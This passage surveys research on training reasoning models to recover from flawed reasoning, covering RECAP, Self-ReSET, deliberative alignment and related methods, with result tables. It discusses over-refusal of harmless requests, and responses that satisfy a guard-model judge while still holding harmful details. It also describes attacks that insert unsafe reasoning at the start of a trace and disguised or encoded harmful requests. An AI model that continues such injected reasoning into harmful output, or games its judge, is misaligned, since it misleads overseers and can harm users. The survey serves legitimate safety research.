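Reasoning models are easily misled by the beginning of a trace. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, tested this with models distilled from R1. The 32B Qwen model responded safely to 72.2% of harmful prompts on its own, but to only 35.1% when it had to continue from the first 200 words of reasoning from a much less safe model.

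Their remedy, RECAP, uses such beginnings in RL. For half of the safety-related prompts, a program inserts up to 500 words of flawed reasoning at the start of the trace. For harmful prompts, a poorly aligned 7B model writes this text, which goes along with the request. For harmless ones, an overcautious version of that model writes text that leads towards a refusal. The model being trained writes the rest, and the reward depends on its final response. It therefore produces its own recovery from a synthetic mistake, much as when Satori restarts from partial solutions.

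Peng and colleagues trained two R1-distilled models on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that a cautious model might refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. The comparison model was trained with the same RL but without the flawed beginnings. The table's first three rows show the share of safe responses, and the fourth shows the share of harmless requests that the model helped with.

| Test | Llama-8B, original | Llama-8B, ordinary RL | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen-14B, original | Qwen-14B, ordinary RL | Qwen-14B, RECAP |
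|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 68.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The same, after flawed reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% | 34.4% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| MATH-500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

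Ordinary RL was enough for direct requests, but RECAP did better on harder cases, including disguised requests with no inserted reasoning. RECAP also avoided the needless refusals that ordinary RL caused in Llama, and its responses were about as long as those from ordinary RL. When Peng and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the reset token, it handled 74.0% of the disguised requests safely but helped with only 75.0% of the harmless requests.

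The method works only if the inserted beginnings are flawed. When the model was given safe reasoning instead, it did worse than with ordinary RL, presumably because it could earn the reward just by continuing that reasoning.

### Starting from the model's own lapses

RECAP's flawed reasoning comes from other models, so it may not resemble the trained model's own lapses. The same mismatch limits training on a teacher's corrected mistakes in mathematics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, instead collect unsafe reasoning from the model during RL:

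1. A guard model labels every token of the model's reasoning as it appears.
2. If two tokens in a row are unsafe, a program cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores it.
3. The model later continues from the stored trace and has to reach an acceptable response.
4. New lapses replace the oldest ones, so the collection keeps up with the model.

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the reward is

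$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful and } y \text{ is safe} \\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless and } y \text{ is safe and not a refusal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers trained three models on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmless. The table shows the share of safe responses to disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
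|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Self-ReSET left scores on MATH-500 almost unchanged. The two distilled models answered harmless requests more often, while Qwen3-8B answered them slightly less often (96.4%, down from 98.8%).

The gains may not come only from using the model's own mistakes, because stored lapses take priority over new prompts, so the model also trains more on requests it handles badly. RECAP's poor result on Qwen3-8B is also uncertain, because Peng and colleagues report that the method raised Qwen3-4B from 80.7% to about 90% on disguised requests, whether a Qwen or a Llama model had written the flawed reasoning.

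Recovery remains difficult when the harmful purpose enters the reasoning gradually. On a test of such traces, Self-ReSET brought the distilled Qwen model to 23.5% and the Llama model to 37%, while RECAP brought them to 2.0% and 10.5%.

### Written recoveries and written policies

Other methods write the whole recovery in advance and train on it with SFT, as HuatuoGPT-o1 does. *AdvChain* (2025) uses 800 traces that correct a move towards a harmful answer and 200 that correct unnecessary hesitation. *REFLECTOR* (2026) starts with SFT on 1,500 examples of step-by-step reflection written by a teacher model. This made responses longer, but the RL stage that followed removed much of the extra length.

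*STAR-S* (2026) is the closest to verifier-guided extension. The model receives a set of safety rules and a flawed beginning, and continues the reasoning from there. If its response is unsafe, it gets a hint and tries again. The filtered traces become SFT data, and the improved model generates the next batch. As in HuatuoGPT-o1, some of the doubts in these traces depend on outside information that the model will not have later.

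*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that OpenAI used for its o-series models. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training, puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt, and has the model write a chain of thought and a response. A judge model that also has the policy then filters the results. The method does not deliberately add mistakes to the reasoning.

This is rejection sampling with extra information in the prompt. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt before SFT, as Zelikman and colleagues removed STaR's hints, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. OpenAI then trains the model with RL, using rewards from the same judge.

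The traces can still show the model reconsidering. In one that OpenAI published, the user encodes a request for help hiding from the police. The model decodes it, considers how to follow the user's instructions, recalls the policy and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect.

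*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested the approach on open models, using different models as teachers and students. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some of their old behaviour. Many prompts that drew an unsafe response on one try drew safe responses on at least five of eight tries. The unsafe responses were also closer to the original model's in their internal representations than the safe ones were. Choosing the response least like the original model's from a set of eight cut the rate of unsafe answers by 28 to 35% on average, but general performance fell by 8 to 11%.

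A weak teacher can also do a lot of damage. The 14B student lost about half of its general performance after training on a 1.5B model's traces. To preserve helpfulness, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) adds example cases to the policy, since a list of rules may not convey how much the right response depends on context.

### How easily can a model satisfy the judge?

How much safer a model appears after training can depend heavily on the measure, because a response can sound responsible and still contain harmful details, or sound compliant and contain nothing useful. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to explain why harmful requests are harmful. The share of responses that a guard model classified as unsafe fell from 92.5% before this training to 35.6% after it, but the share with usable harmful details fell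 only from 27.5% to 20.8%. Much of the improvement in the guard model's ratings therefore came from responses that had offered little practical help.

The risk is greater when the same guard model is used at several stages, because if it misses a type of harm, training will not remove that harm and the test will not reveal it. In the reset-token experiment, Llama Guard 2 filtered the data, selected the unsafe openings and graded the results. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise used one guard model as filter, reward and final judge.

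Peng and colleagues used different judges for training and testing, and had three people check 250 responses. The reviewers judged 82.0% of the responses safe after ordinary RL and 92.8% after RECAP, and GPT-4o's figures were within a percentage point. RECAP's gains are evidently not just an artifact of the guard model that supplied its reward.

Judges that read the reasoning might also favour traces that quote the right rule even if the rule had no influence on the answer. OpenAI's filter selects whole traces, so this could affect its SFT data. According to BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, the judge scores the responses in the RL stage. That puts less direct pressure on the written reasoning.

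### Do the unsafe beginnings do harm?

SFT on a complete recovery trace makes the model more likely to produce the unsafe beginning as well as the recovery. Unsafe reasoning may itself contain dangerous information, so this matters more here than in medicine, where a wrong first diagnosis does little harm if the model corrects it.

The reset-token method and RECAP both exclude the inserted text from the loss. DPO on the reset examples avoids the problem too, because it trains on the ratio between two responses' probabilities. Both responses begin with the same unsafe opening $u$, so its probability cancels:

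$$\frac{\pi_\theta(u, \text{reset}, y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, u)}{\pi_\theta(\text{rest of } y^- \mid x, u)}$$

Excluding the mistake does not stop a model from learning that recoveries normally follow mistakes. Suppose a model's reasoning becomes unsafe in a share $m$ of cases and the model recovers from a share $c$ of these, so its rate of unsafe answers is $m(1-c)$. If $m$ doubles from 20% to 40% while $c$ rises from 50% to 90%, the rate of unsafe answers falls from 10% to 4%. The model would look safer in tests of final answers, although its reasoning becomes unsafe twice as often.

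RL gives a model little reason to start with unsafe reasoning on purpose and then recover, because a response that was safe from the start earns the same reward. However, safety scores fell from their peak when Peng and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning into every harmful prompt instead of half of them, apparently because the model got no practice at starting its reasoning safely.

Neither study establishes how often the trained models make mistakes in their reasoning. On disguised requests with no inserted reasoning, the RECAP model reflected in 74.2% of its traces, compared with 43.9% for the model trained with ordinary RL. The RECAP model may reflect more because it makes more mistakes, or because it checks its reasoning more often. In one example, it declines a disguised request only after working out what the request means, which is sensible caution.

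Llama's use of the reset token is harder to explain as caution. It reset on half of the harmful prompts, although the same model trained without resets answered only about 5% of them unsafely. The researchers attribute the extra resets partly to Llama resetting after safe beginnings. A direct test would count how many responses begin unsafely before and after training, separately from how many recover.

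### Does the habit last?

The closest evidence on durability comes from models that answer without reasoning first. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 9,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. Some versions learned plain, fixed refusals, and others learned to switch to the same refusals after an unsafe beginning. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on 10,000 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response.

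| Model | Plain refusals, at first | Recoveries, at first | Plain refusals, after further training | Recoveries, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 64.8% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 15.7% | 86.5% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 77.4% | 79.8% | 82.0% |

Recovery examples made Qwen and Llama less safe at first, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the unsafe text before the refusal. After further training, the versions of each model trained with and without recovery examples were about equally unsafe. Zhang and colleagues say the examples slowed the decline in safety, but for Qwen and Llama, the rate of harmful responses rose less mainly because it started higher.

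The wording of the refusals mattered more. Training Llama on varied explanations that fitted each request, without an unsafe beginning, gave a final rate of 60.6% instead of 79.8%. The original model assigned these explanations much higher probability, which is consistent with evidence from mathematics that models learn better from text similar to their own output.

Safe behaviour lost during fine-tuning may be easy to restore. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples had made a model less safe, training on 50 safety examples was enough to restore its safe behaviour. After fine-tuning on fewer harmless examples, starting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses with fixed text cut its rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without retraining. The model had evidently kept much of its ability to respond safely but no longer used it by default.

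*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tries to build in safety before the usual fine-tuning. The base model writes structured documents and reasoning traces about safety and general tasks, then trains on the ones that are accepted. These contain no deliberate mistakes.
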